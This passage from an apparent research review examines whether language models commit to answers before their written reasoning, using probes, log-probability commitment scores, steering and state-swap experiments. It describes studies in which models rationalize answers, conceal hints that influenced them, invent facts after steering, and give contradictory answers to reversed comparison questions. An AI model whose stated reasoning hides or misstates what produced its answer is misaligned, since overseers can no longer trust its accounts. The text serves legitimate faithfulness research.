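In DecisionDepth, the final answer became readable only when the model was about to write it. Sixteen tokens before the answer's first mention in the conclusion, the probe identified it 18.2% of the time. This rose to 39.3% four tokens before and 85.7% one token before, then fell to 38.9% two tokens after. Researchers who tested only one token before the mention could have mistaken the high score for evidence of a settled decision.

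However, the model may not have worked out the answer at the earlier positions. DecisionDepth requires the model to follow a chain of rules, and the researchers chose positions before the right candidate appears. The result shows that a probe can read a name that is not the answer, but it does not show that probes in other experiments do so.

Upcoming words are a weaker explanation for a probe's success at the pre-reasoning position. In the sports task, the words right after the colon usually introduce the player, whichever answer follows. A probe could still detect words further ahead that differ between "yes" and "no" replies. Researchers could test this by training a second probe at the colon to predict the first informative words of the reasoning, then checking which probe predicts its target better.

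### Planting a signal to test the probe

To check whether their probe was simply too weak to find the final answer, Han and colleagues added the vector for the correct candidate to the hidden states and retrained the probe. With Qwen3.5-4B on DecisionDepth, it reached 97.5%, compared with 22.1% on the unaltered states. It reached 31.7% when the vector was added at a tenth of that strength, and 24.9% at about a thirtieth. The probe can therefore detect a fairly weak signal of this kind, but it could still miss an answer that the model represents in a different direction.

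Larger probes on the state before the reasoning, up to a neural network with 6.3 million parameters, memorised more of the training questions but did not generalise to new ones. As probe size increased, accuracy on the training questions rose from 30.0% to 95.9%, but accuracy on new questions stayed between 15.7% and 19.3%, around the chance level of 17.6%.

Next, Han and colleagues looked for the model's final answer in its activations at the end of MMLU prompts, before any reasoning. Their first probe could not recover even a planted signal, so they discarded the result. They then tried a probe that represented the four options by fixed codes for their positions. It recovered a planted code 100% of the time at full dose and 88.2% of the time at a tenth of that dose. On unaltered activations, it identified the final answer 26.6% of the time, against 25% by chance.

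This result need not conflict with Cox and colleagues' high scores, because their probes predict the meaning of the answer, while Han and colleagues' probe predicts which of four slots holds it. By the end of the prompt, the model might favour the content of one option without having mapped it to a slot. The planted codes cannot test for this, because they show only that the probe would find a slot code if there were one.

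### A reversal on Qwen3-8B

The order of the two targets reversed when Han and colleagues let Qwen3-8B think before answering 467 MMLU questions. This time the probe combined the hidden states of all the text so far, and they tested it wherever the next option letter in the reasoning differed from the final answer. At the earlier of two layers, the probe beat a baseline that always gave the target's most common letter by 62.8 percentage points for the final answer and by 23.0 for the next mention.

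Before the reasoning had mentioned any option letter, the probe was already 40.2 points above the baseline for the final answer, so it was not simply copying letters from the text. The difference between its results for the final answer and for the next letter mentioned is harder to interpret, because the final answer stays the same throughout a reply while the next mention changes. Someone who chose one letter per question with hindsight would always get the final answer right but would get the next mention right only 57.7% of the time.

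The reversal may occur because many exam questions require recall, so the model can favour an answer early, whereas in DecisionDepth it has to follow the chain first. Han and colleagues cannot confirm this, because the model, task, probe and positions all changed together. In an exploratory test, Qwen3.5-4B also favoured the final answer on MMLU, by 35.6 points at one layer, so the change of model probably doesn't fully explain the reversal.

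They tried to separate the factors by running both models on both tasks, but the probes for the next mention did not train reliably on DecisionDepth. They reported no accuracies for those cases and warned against treating a probe that fails to train as evidence that the information is missing. The probe on another reasoning model, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, failed a different control. It scored 42.6% even with shuffled labels for the next mention, above the expected third, because models tend to discuss the options in order. They therefore did not count that model as support for their main result.

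### Swapping states

Han and colleagues also tried to change what Qwen3.5-4B wrote on DecisionDepth. They first steered the hidden states in the direction that would switch the probe's prediction to another candidate. As a check, they applied the steering at the point where the model writes its answer, and it changed none of 400 answers. Since the method failed even there, they drew no conclusion from it.

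In an exploratory follow-up, the whole layer-20 hidden state from just before the model names one candidate was replaced with the state from just before it names another. The model then named the second candidate 70.0% of the time, compared with 8.6% when the substitute came from a random position in the same reply. When the substitute came from just before another mention of the original candidate, the model still named the original candidate 98.2% of the time.

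With the swaps, the final answer changed in 0.5% of the altered replies, compared with 0.3% of the unaltered ones. So the state that controls the next name seems to have little influence on the answer here. But Han and colleagues did not decide in advance how small a difference would count as no effect, and they point out that a state just before a name has to contain what later layers need to produce that name. They do not claim that the model lacks an early decision, that upcoming words explain other researchers' probe scores, or that the next mention causes the answer.

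### Measuring commitment from the model's own probabilities

Zhang and colleagues define commitment without a trained probe, using the model's own probabilities of continuing with each answer. For a continuation $y$ made of the tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, the score at state $\xi$ is

$$S(y \mid \xi) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid \xi, y_{<t})$$

If several wordings express the same answer, they add up the probabilities of those wordings before taking the logarithm. For a yes-or-no question, the model's preference is then the difference

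$$\delta(\xi) = S(\text{yes} \mid \xi) - S(\text{no} \mid \xi)$$

A positive $\delta$ favours "yes" and a negative one "no". The model counts as committed once $\delta$ favours its eventual answer by at least 2, provided that answer then stays ahead. A margin of 2 gives the favoured answer a probability of about 88%, considering only the two answers. The lead is the number of tokens between the start of commitment and the first position where software can extract the answer from the text.

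The experiment covered the original questions about even sums, two variants that changed the wording of the prompt or the answer words, and a third that asked which of two sums was larger. A repeat of the experiment used stricter templates. Another test applied a simple rule that stops as soon as the preference reaches 2 and has favored the same answer over the last three positions. The rule uses no information about how the reply ends.

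| Task | Mean lead, main run | Mean lead, stricter run | Stopping rule correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the sum even? | 17.4 tokens | 3.5 tokens | 52.1% |
| Reworded prompt | 19.7 | 4.7 | 52.1% |
| Other answer words | 17.2 | 4.2 | 51.0% |
| Is the first sum larger? | 31.1 | 13.7 | 95.3% |

This method avoids several of the problems with probes. It has no training data or weights of its own, so it can't learn cues or calculate an answer. It also follows the model's answer rather than the correct one. In eight replies on the comparison task, the preference settled on the wrong answer, and the reply ended with that answer. The method also doesn't rely on replays of a deterministic run.

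The result on even sums is still partly open to the problem of upcoming words. In the main template for this task, the model writes the total, then "even" or "odd", and only then its verdict. The software ignores everything before the verdict, although a person could read the answer from the line above. The median lead was 10 tokens, which by a rough count starts about where the model finishes writing the total. Much of the lead may therefore be the tokens the template uses to restate a result already in the text.

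The stopping rule is more informative about the start of the reply. On the main even-sum task, it stopped almost immediately, on average about 43 tokens before the verdict, and its predictions were no better than guessing. The model's probabilities clearly favoured one answer before it had added any numbers, but the favoured answer then switched about four times on average. On the comparison task, the rule also stopped almost immediately, but it was right 95.3% of the time. A rough look at the numbers often reveals which sum is larger, but not whether a total is even. A strong early preference can therefore predict the answer well on some tasks and not at all on others, and it is impossible to tell which without the rest of the reply.

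The measure also depends on the wording of the answers. When Zhang and colleagues scored the bare answer words instead of full final lines in the stricter run, the favoured answer stayed the same at 99–100% of positions on two tasks but at only 89–92% on the other two. They therefore describe $\delta$ as a preference between specified continuations, not a general belief. Commitment also requires that the preference never switch later, so researchers can identify it only after the reply is complete.

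## Whether changing the early state changes the answer

To test whether an answer depends on the hidden state that a probe reads, researchers change the model's hidden states and check whether its answer changes too. Cox et al. and Esakkiraja et al. both did this by steering, and both flipped many answers or actions. The strength of this evidence depends on which tokens they steered.

### Adding the probe's direction

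Cox and colleagues steer with the probe $\mathbf{w}$, the average "yes" state minus the average "no" state. As the model writes its reply, they add a multiple of this vector to the hidden state at the layer where the probe worked best:

$$\tilde{\mathbf{x}}_t = \mathbf{x}_t + \alpha\,\mathbf{w} \qquad \text{for every position } t > t_0$$

$t_0$ is the colon at the end of the prompt, and $\alpha$ is the steering strength. A positive $\alpha$ pushes towards "yes" and a negative one towards "no". The experiment includes only questions that the model had answered correctly. For "no" answers, $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 20 in steps of 2, and for "yes" answers it goes from 0 to −20. The flip rate is the share of answers that change.

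In the earlier two-dimensional example, the probe was (2, −1). Adding it to the "no" state (1, 3) gives (3, 2), which scored as a clear "yes". The vector (1, 2) has the same length as the probe but is perpendicular to it. Adding (1, 2) instead moves the state just as far, to (2, 5), but the dot product with the probe stays at −1, so the state is no closer to "yes".

Even the weakest steering, $\alpha = 2$, moves a state twice the distance between the average "no" and average "yes" states at the colon. Under the earlier bell-curve assumption, the probe's AUC for Gemma 2 9B on sports implies that this shift is about five times the standard deviation among states with the same answer. An edit that large could change answers simply by disrupting the model.

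### Random vectors and damaged models

To check for this, Cox and colleagues also steer with a random vector $\mathbf{r}_j$, drawn afresh for each question $j$, that is perpendicular to the probe and equally long:

$$\langle \mathbf{r}_j, \mathbf{w} \rangle = 0, \qquad \|\mathbf{r}_j\| = \|\mathbf{w}\|$$

The probe's direction flipped more answers than random vectors did for all five instruction-tuned models on all four tasks, so the size of the edit alone does not explain the flips. The gap was widest for Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B, mainly because random vectors affected these larger models less.

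On the smaller models, random vectors had a considerable effect, and the flip rate tended to level off at around 50%, as it would if the models were guessing. If a share $c$ of the replies are coin-flip guesses and the rest keep their original answers, the flip rate is $c/2$, which approaches 50% as more of the replies become guesses. A damaged model might also favour one option, but a fixed preference for "yes" could not explain flips in both directions.

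Strong steering also produced more replies without a readable final answer. Cox and colleagues left out any setting with fewer than 20 readable replies, and they had to end most series before reaching the highest strength. The flip rates cover only readable replies, which become fewer at high strengths and may be unusual.

A random vector is a fairly weak control. Hidden states have thousands of dimensions, and a random direction probably has little to do with the features the model uses. Many directions that carry information about the task might have a larger effect than a random one, whether or not they represent the answer. A stricter control would be a direction that the model uses for something else.

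On GPT-OSS 20B, flip rates were low for both kinds of vector on every task, even Anachronisms, where the probe worked well. Cox and colleagues speculate that reinforcement learning may be the reason, but the steering method may also be unsuitable for this model. GPT-OSS is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks. Esakkiraja and colleagues left it out of their own steering experiments because they thought it needed a different technique.

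A direction fitted at the colon could also be a poor match for tokens deep inside a long chain of thought. Zhang and colleagues found a similar problem across prompt formats. Their linear readout of Qwen3-4B-Instruct's preference between "yes" and "no" reached correlations of 0.93 to 0.96 within one format, but did worse on formats absent from its training data.

### False premises and conclusions that do not follow

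After a flip, the reply usually still contains reasoning, which now leads to a wrong answer. Cox and colleagues had another language model, GPT-5-mini, judge whether each of these replies had a false premise and whether its conclusion followed from its premises. They call a reply a confabulation if only a premise is false, a non-entailment if the premises are true but the conclusion doesn't follow, and a hallucination if it has both faults.

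In one confabulation, the model answered a sports question about Lionel Messi correctly without steering, but when steered with $\alpha = 8$, it wrote that Messi is a basketball player and answered "yes".

In one non-entailment, Qwen 2.5 1.5B received a prompt in which a jeep is older than a wagon and a sports car is older than the jeep. With $\alpha = 6$, the model correctly worked out that the sports car is older than the wagon, but then concluded that "A sports car is the newest" is plausible.

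Cox and colleagues checked the judge by having it classify 200 of the replies a second time. It gave the same label 81.5% of the time, which measures its consistency but not its accuracy. In its first pass, it labelled 108 replies as hallucinations, 47 as confabulations and 40 as non-entailments. It labelled the other five as sound, which must be a mistake because all the answers were wrong. Hallucinations became more common as the steering got stronger, so damage to the model probably explains some of the flips.

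Valid reasoning from true premises cannot end in a wrong answer, so each of these replies had to contain at least one fault. The presence of faults therefore doesn't show that the model fixed its answer first and then generated reasoning to support it. Cox and colleagues argue instead from the kinds of fault. Confabulations are coherent and fit the new answer, which would be unlikely if steering had damaged the model generally. In non-entailments, the answer changes even though the written premises don't support the new one, so steering cannot be working only through the text.

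Neither argument shows that the model commits to an answer early. The vector is still present when the model writes its answer, so it could cause a non-entailment by pushing the model towards "yes" only at that point. In a confabulation, the vector could make the model more likely to write that Messi plays basketball, and the model could then base its answer on that statement, in which case the written reasoning would be producing the answer.

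In the earlier test, planted errors without steering flipped 52–78% of answers on Anachronisms, depending on the model, but only 10–38% on Social Chemistry. This suggests that false text alone could account for many flips on some tasks and few on others.

### Steering tool calls

Esakkiraja and colleagues steered two reasoning models using their average states just before the reasoning. They subtracted the average for replies without a tool call from the average for replies with one. They added the resulting vector to encourage a call when the model had not made one, and subtracted it to discourage a call when it had. Each flip rate comes from 100 held-out examples. The steering strengths were 4, 8 and 12, except for GLM on BFCL, where the activations were larger and required strengths of 10, 20 and 30. The last two columns compare the average length of the reasoning with and without steering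 at the highest strength.

| Model and benchmark | Push | Flip rate, by rising strength | Reasoning length if action flipped | Reasoning length if it did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | against a call | 10%, 26%, 49% | ×1.38 | ×2.30 |
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | towards a call | 16%, 38%, 62% | ×1.75 | ×0.98 |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | against a call | 6%, 12%, 26% | ×1.79 | ×1.78 |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | towards a call | 11%, 32%, 53% | ×1.39 | ×1.00 |
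| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | against a call | 10%, 9%, 11% | ×1.51 | ×0.95 |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | towards a call | 3%, 13%, 21% | ×1.05 | ×1.40 |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | against a call | 9%, 27%, 58% | ×2.02 | ×2.18 |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | towards a call | 29%, 52%, 79% | ×1.34 | ×1.16 |

(For the first row, another count in the paper gives 45 flips at the highest strength instead of 49.)

As a control, Esakkiraja and colleagues steered with a direction from an unrelated true-or-false task of similar size. It flipped no actions for either model on either benchmark. This is better evidence than a comparison with random vectors, because the control direction also separates two outcomes that the models distinguish. The result also makes it unlikely that the lost tool calls were due to steering damaging the model. A badly damaged model would often fail to produce a valid call, but the control direction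 removed none.

The effect was weaker when Qwen3-4B had its thinking turned off. At the highest strength on When2Call, steering against a call flipped 18% of actions without thinking and 49% with it. Steering towards a call flipped 29% without thinking and 62% with it. If the early state alone fixed the action, leaving out the reasoning should make little difference. Thinking makes the reply longer, which gives the vector more tokens to act on, and the altered reasoning can then affect the action. The vector may also fit the model's states less well when thinking is off.

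Steering often made the reasoning longer, even when the action stayed the same. When Qwen3-4B still called a tool on When2Call after steering, its reasoning grew from an average of 208 tokens to 477. Longer reasoning therefore does not show that the model is justifying a new action.

After steering, the model's reasoning often justified the new action. In the "play baby Shark" example, Qwen3-4B reasoned that the user wanted the song and that the volume control was the available tool, so it set the volume to 100. In another example, the model immediately searched for a unisex salon in Pleasanton without steering. When steered against the call, it reasoned that it might also need the name of the state, then asked the user for more information.

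GPT 5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 sorted the changes in reasoning into six categories. They agreed on 62% to 93% of pairs, well above the one in six expected from random labels. The paper uses 1 in 36 instead, which is the chance of both judges picking one particular category. In 108 of the 161 flips towards a call on which the judges agreed, the reasoning invented facts, default values or user intentions. In another 48, it acknowledged an obstacle but dismissed it on weak grounds. Only 4 of 88 flips away from a call fell into those two categories, while 61 showed lengthy hedging or wavering.

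Much of this difference probably comes from the task. The model has to invent something or ignore an obstacle to justify calling a tool that does not fit the request, but doubt is enough to justify not calling one. Esakkiraja and colleagues interpret the invented reasons as rationalizations of the change in action. However, the vector was also present while the model wrote those reasons, so it could have produced the reasons, which then led to the call.

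### Edits that would test the early state

Cox and colleagues add the vector at every token after the prompt, including those that state the answer. Edits to later tokens cannot affect the colon's hidden state, so the state that the probe read stays the same. The answers still flipped, which shows that the direction matters at later tokens but does not show that the early state fixes the answer. Esakkiraja and colleagues steer both while the model processes the prompt and while it writes, so their results cannot isolate the effect of the early state either.

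Cox and colleagues acknowledge that steering may work partly by biasing the answer tokens directly. They conclude that the direction has a causal effect on the answer and is available before the reasoning, but take no position on whether steering changes an early commitment.

A more direct test would add the vector only at the colon and then let the model write normally. Later tokens can attend to the altered state, so if the answer flipped, that would show that information at the colon can affect it. Researchers could then repeat the edit while keeping the original reasoning text fixed. If the answer still flipped, the information must be able to reach it without going through the text. If the answer flipped only when the model wrote new reasoning, the effect probably went through the text. If the answer didn't flip, the result would be harder to interpret, because the model could still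 work out the answer from the rest of the prompt.

Cox and colleagues suggest that future work steer the model during its reasoning but stop before it states its answer. If the answers still flipped, steering the answer tokens directly could not be the cause. This test would not isolate the effect of the early state, however, because the steering would still cover all the reasoning.

Other studies have also restricted where they steer, but with directions that do not represent an answer. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) steers models with directions for emotions such as fear while they make choices involving risk. In several tasks, steering only the thinking had broadly the same effect as steering both the thinking and the final response, so much of the influence seems to pass through the reasoning.

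*TrustMI* (2026) steers only the user's turn in the prompt, using a direction for how much an assistant trusts its user. Qwen3.5-9B then reasons without steering, but the edit still changes how often it carries out harmful tasks. As a side effect, steering lowers the score on harmless tasks by 5.0 points with thinking and 14.6 without. An edit to the prompt's hidden states can therefore still affect what the model does after a chain of thought, although the reasoning may weaken some of its effects.

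A brief edit at the start of a reply can also affect the rest of it. In *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026), steering Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct made "Let" its most probable first word, and the model switched from answering directly to reasoning step by step. The steering changed whether the model reasoned, which is different from changing the answer it favoured.

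*Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) comes closer to testing an answer. Its models reason in a short series of hidden states instead of words. The researchers ran pairs of problems with the same last input but different intermediate values, and swapped a state from one problem into the other. Swapping the state at the marker that opens the reasoning produced the other problem's answer 90.1% of the time. The rate fell to 80.1% and 71.5% at the next two positions, and to 0.5% by the fifth reasoning step.

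Those swaps changed an intermediate value that the model still had to use to calculate the answer, so changing an early state can change the answer even if that state doesn't contain it. An edit at the colon could have the same problem. If the direction for "yes" partly represents some fact about the sentence, changing it could flip the answer even though the model had not yet reached a conclusion.

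*When Steering Fails in Latent Reasoning* (2026) found that task information could be read from a model's hidden reasoning, but steering along the corresponding directions had little effect on the text the model then wrote. Researchers need to check separately whether the information is present, whether the edit changes it, and whether that change affects the output. In Han and colleagues' state swaps, for example, the edit often changed the next name the model wrote but almost never its final answer.

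### When an early state counts as a plan

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets two conditions for saying that a model has planned a word. An internal representation of the word must cause the model to write that word later (forward planning) and to write text that leads up to it (backward planning). A successful probe is not enough to show planning, because a probe could predict many later numbers in a sequence like 0, 2, 4, 6 even though the model needs no plan to continue it.

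One test prompt begins "Someone who handles financial records is". The model must choose between "a" and "an" before writing "accountant". In Qwen3-14B, Hanna and Ameisen found features representing "accountant" that were active before the model wrote the article. Setting such planning features to zero made a correct "an" less likely. On examples where a model had wrongly favoured "a", making the features five times stronger raised the probability of "an", while strengthening random features did not help.

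They then looked for longer plans in rhyming couplets. At the end of the first line, they weakened the features for its rhyme, strengthened those for a different rhyme, and let the model write the second line. The larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with about 60% success on ordinary rhymes. Like an edit at the colon, this edit changes only an early position and leaves the later text unsteered.

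To test for backward planning, researchers removed the last word from the original and altered second lines, then steered the model towards the new rhyme. It produced that rhyme about equally often in both cases. The early edit could change the final word and also changed some of the words before it, but those earlier changes did not make the new rhyme more likely.

To count as planning in a chain of thought, the state at the colon would have to cause the final "yes" and also shape the reasoning to support it. Confabulations look like the result of both effects, and non-entailments look like forward planning alone, where the state causes the answer without shaping the reasoning. But steering at every token cannot establish that the state at the colon has either effect. Commitment requires less than planning, because a model could have settled on "yes" and still write reasoning that does nothing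 to support it.

Researchers could measure the second condition with a test like the one on couplets. They would take the reasoning from a reply steered only at the colon, remove the conclusion, and have the unsteered model write the ending. If the model gave the new answer more often than it did after its original reasoning, the early edit would have shaped the text to support that answer.

### Moving states into direct-answer runs

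Researchers can also replace the state before a reply with one from a run in which the model reasoned. In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026), Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas saved hidden states from chains of thought on GSM8K and inserted them one at a time into runs where the same model answered directly. Some of these states led to the correct answer, even when the original chain of thought had ended in a wrong one. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) moved the outputs of attention components from reasoning runs into direct ones, which made the direct runs behave more like the reasoning runs.

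In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas extended this to 25 tasks. They inserted each saved state at the last prompt token, before the model wrote anything, and checked whether the reply was correct. On average, 17% of the states worked for Llama 3.1 8B and 28% for Qwen 2.5 7B. For each question, they averaged the states that worked ($\mathbf{c}^+$) and those that failed ($\mathbf{c}^-$), and combined them into a direction:

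$$\mathbf{d} \propto \mathbf{c}^+ - 0.5\,\mathbf{c}^-$$

They then rotated the model's state at the last prompt token to point along $\mathbf{d}$, keeping its length the same. They made this edit once, in one late layer, and let the model write normally.

| Method | Llama accuracy | Llama tokens | Qwen accuracy | Qwen tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 46% | 1 | 52% | 1 |
| Chain of thought | 69% | 197 | 77% | 245 |
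| Rotated to the question's own direction | 85% | 19 | 86% | 19 |
| Rotated to the average failed state | 9% | 4 | 16% | 6 |
| Rotated to one direction per task | 46% | 8 | 50% | 15 |

A single edit before the first written token can therefore strongly affect the final answer. But the researchers used the answer key to choose which states to average, so the 85% accuracy does not mean that the model already had most of the answers. On a yes-or-no question, states that pushed towards "yes" or "no" at random would be right about half the time, and choosing with the key would keep those that pushed the right way. Rotating towards the average failed state made the models much less accurate than when they answered directly without the edit, so the same method can also steer them towards wrong answers.

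Luck is a less likely explanation for problems with open-ended numerical answers. On GSM8K, the rotated Llama model still wrote steps such as "$21 + $50 = $71", though it averaged 39 tokens, compared with 179 for an ordinary chain of thought. The edit seems to have started a short calculation instead of supplying a finished result.

Using a single direction for each task did not improve accuracy, even on the questions used to compute that direction. On a yes-or-no task, the direction towards the correct answer points to "yes" for some questions and "no" for others, so the directions partly cancel when averaged. Cox and colleagues avoid this by grouping states by the answer rather than by whether it was correct.

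The state transfers show how much a state inserted before the reply can affect it, but the model's own state may normally have less effect. The edited replies were also only about a tenth as long as ordinary chains of thought, so the edit's effect had to last through much less text. A closer test would swap the colon states of two sports questions with opposite answers and let the model write its usual reasoning for each.

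## When an early answer makes the written reasoning a rationalization

A model that already leans towards an answer at the colon may go on to explain that answer honestly, check it, or give a false account of where it came from. Only a false account deserves to be called a rationalization. Two conditions must hold in addition to the answer being decodable:

- The answer would have been the same without the written reasoning.
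- The text hides or misstates what produced the answer.

The first condition makes the earlier definition of post-hoc rationalization testable, and the second turns it into a criticism.

| What the reasoning does | Same answer without it? | Does the text give the real basis? |
|---|---|---|
| Works out the answer | No | Yes |
| Works out the answer under a hidden influence | No | Only in part |
| Explains an answer already known | Yes | Yes |
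| Checks an answer already known | Yes, unless the check fails | Yes |
| Rationalizes an answer | Yes | No |

Suppose the model already leans towards "plausible" in the question about Mbappé. The reasoning is a check if the model then recalls which sport uses the phrase "studs up" and would change its answer if the sport were not football. The reasoning is a rationalization if the model leans that way because a user said the answer is (B), but the written reasoning mentions only football.

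Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) point out in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* that post-hoc reasoning can be faithful, and that reasoning can be unfaithful without being post-hoc. There is some evidence that the two don't always occur together in practice. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) reports that models with strong beliefs about a question mostly gave the same answer with and without reasoning, while unfaithful reasoning was more likely when their beliefs were weak.

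Nobody can check either condition by reading the text. *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) therefore recommends causal tests, such as activation patching, before anyone relies on a chain of thought as an explanation.

### Removing or replacing the reasoning

Lanham and colleagues tested the first condition on a model with 175 billion parameters and eight multiple-choice tasks. They cut off each chain of thought after every sentence and asked the model for an answer. The full reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of science questions, but more than 60% of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra problems. How much the reasoning affected the answer was only loosely related to how much it improved accuracy. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions, reasoning raised accuracy by only one point, yet the answers depended on the reasoning more than they did on any other task except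 AQuA.

Cox and colleagues ran two similar tests on their five instruction-tuned models, using 50 correct replies for each model and task. In the first, they removed the reasoning by replacing the reply with an ellipsis and the words that introduce the final answer. They left the reasoning in the prompt's worked examples. In the second, they had GPT-5 change a few words of the tested model's reasoning so that it implied the opposite answer without stating it. The table gives the percentage of answers that changed, first after removal and then after substitution.

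| Task | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 4, 52 | 2, 70 | 14, 62 | 10, 78 | 6, 78 |
| Social Chemistry | 2, 10 | 0, 18 | 2, 12 | 0, 38 | 0, 14 |
| Sports | 10, 28 | 52, 54 | 32, 16 | 16, 38 | 10, 42 |
| Logical Deduction | 2, 40 | 20, 38 | 0, 18 | 0, 30 | 10, 36 |

Removing the generated reasoning changed at most 20% of the answers in 18 of the 20 cases. Cox and colleagues conclude that in most cases the final answer does not depend on that reasoning. The test supports the slightly weaker claim that the text is usually unnecessary. If the early state and the text both support "yes", the model may use both and still give the same answer when either one is removed.

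A model can also keep the same answer when its written reasoning is removed, even if it hasn't worked out the question. Gemma 2 2B seems able to work out only about a quarter of the deduction puzzles in a single pass. If it guessed the rest afresh each time, removing the reasoning would change about 30% of its correct answers, but it changed only 2%. A habit such as preferring "no" when unsure would produce this stability, and would also fit the probe's low AUC on the same puzzles.

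### Why an early answer can still be open to revision

On Anachronisms, removing the reasoning changed 2–14% of answers, but replacing it with misleading reasoning changed 52–78%. These results are compatible because the model can draw on both the prompt and the text when it writes its answer. As a simplification, suppose that each contributes to the balance between "yes" and "no", measured as a difference in log-probability:

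$$\delta_{\text{final}} = \delta_{\text{early}} + \delta_{\text{text}}$$

Suppose the early state contributes +3 to the log-odds of "yes", which alone gives "yes" a probability of 95%. The model's own reasoning might add 2 and make it more certain. An ellipsis in place of the reasoning adds nothing, so the answer stays "yes". A misleading chain of thought that contributes −5 brings the total to −2 and lowers the probability of "yes" to 12%. Cox and colleagues describe an answer like this, which is available early but still open to revision, as "held defeasibly".

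This makes it harder to call the reasoning on Anachronisms a sham, because the models evidently take account of what it contains. But reasoning is only useful as a check if it sometimes finds a mistake. The probes predicted the final answers on this task almost perfectly, so the reasoning the models wrote themselves can rarely have changed the answer the probes had predicted. One way to test whether models check their answers is to count how often reasoning corrects a wrong forced answer. In Sarfati and colleagues' forecasting experiments, it corrected 4% of them.

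Following the written reasoning is not always good. Cox and colleagues imagine a model that receives a question it could answer in one pass and a scratchpad with a mistake in it. If the model gives the correct answer, it departs from the written reasoning, but most users would prefer that to the wrong answer. Misleading reasoning changed far fewer answers on Social Chemistry. The models may have been ignoring the text or rejecting a bad argument, and the flip rate cannot distinguish between the two.

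### The exception, Gemma 2 9B on sports

For Gemma 2 9B on the sports questions, the probe's AUC is 0.956, yet removing the reasoning changed 52% of the answers. The simplest interpretation is that the early activations predict which answer the reasoning will lead to, and the model needs the reasoning to produce that answer.

The model's accuracy suggests that this is only part of the explanation. It scored 89.0% with reasoning and 77.8% without, so at least three quarters of the answers it got right after reasoning were also right when it answered directly. If removal had the same effect as a direct-answer prompt, it should have changed at most about 25% of the correct answers. The measured figure was 52%, and with 50 replies its margin of error is about 14 percentage points, too small to explain the difference.

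Guessing on a yes-or-no question would also produce a flip rate near 50%. So would always choosing (A) after an ellipsis, because the options are shuffled. Gemma 2 9B may therefore contain a judgement about the sentence that a probe can read but the model does not convert into a letter in this unfamiliar format. A few words of reasoning, such as "this is plausible", might be enough for the model to convert it. Researchers could test this by trying several ways of cutting the reasoning short and checking whether the model favours one letter.

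The other exception also suggests that the format mattered. Qwen 2.5 1.5B changed 32% of its sports answers when the reasoning was missing but only 16% when the reasoning was misleading. If the model had needed the content of its reasoning, false content should have changed more answers than missing content. The difference is eight replies out of 50, so it could be due to chance.

### Influences that the text leaves out

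Removal tests do not address the second condition, because they do not reveal what produced the answer. Researchers test this condition by adding an influence themselves. Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, reordered the options in the worked examples so that the right answer was always in the same place. This pattern strongly influenced the models' answers, but the models' explanations misrepresented the reason for those answers.

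Later experiments often use an explicit hint, such as a remark that an expert favours (B). If the model chooses (B) only when given the hint, the hint changed its answer, and researchers can check whether the reasoning mentions it. Cox and colleagues report that Chen and colleagues (2025) found that models revealed their use of hints in less than 20% of samples. *Lie to Me* (2026) reviews other studies of reasoning models. One found three of these models substantially more faithful than models without reasoning training, but it tested only hints that appeal to a user's opinion. In another, Cornish and Rogers gave DeepSeek-R1 445 logic puzzles, and it acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

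That last difference may have an innocent explanation. Omitting a hint from the written reasoning is evidence of rationalization only if the hint changed the answer. If the model would have given the same answer without the hint, leaving it out misstates nothing.

Even then, a hint experiment tests only one of the two conditions. A hint for (B) might settle the answer before the reasoning begins, or it might lead the model to write arguments for (B) that then lead it to that answer. In the second case, the reasoning is unfaithful but still helped produce the answer. To tell the cases apart, researchers could give the model the hint and force an answer before it reasons. If the forced answer matches the hint and the later reasoning never mentions the hint, both conditions hold.

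### The same answer to opposite questions

Models can also write misleading reasoning without any planted hint. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked 15 production models and one pretrained model to compare two things, such as the locations of two places or the release dates of two films. They also asked each question with the two things swapped, so the correct answer was "yes" to one version and "no" to the other.

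For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered no when asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, and explained that India is in the Northern Hemisphere. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it often answered no again and explained that "south of" has no useful meaning for places on different continents. Each argument looks reasonable alone, but no single rule supports both answers.

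Arcuschin and colleagues sampled ten replies to each question in 4,834 pairs. They counted a pair as unfaithful if the model's accuracy differed by at least 50 percentage points between the two questions and the errors went in the same direction as a general bias towards "yes" or "no" on that type of comparison.

| Model | Unfaithful pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
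| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking for up to 1,024 tokens | 0.04% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate rose slightly when it could think for up to 64,000 tokens, so more thinking was not always better. On some questions, the version with less thinking declined to answer for lack of information, while the version with more thinking invented reasons for an answer.

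Arcuschin and colleagues also trained probes and found that the models' activations partly encoded the biases before the reasoning began. They interpret the pattern as rationalization but say they have not established the direction of causation. A change in wording might lead a model to recall different facts, which might then lead to a different answer. They argue against this explanation because the errors are systematic, and because a model sometimes keeps its facts for one version of a question and alters them for the other.

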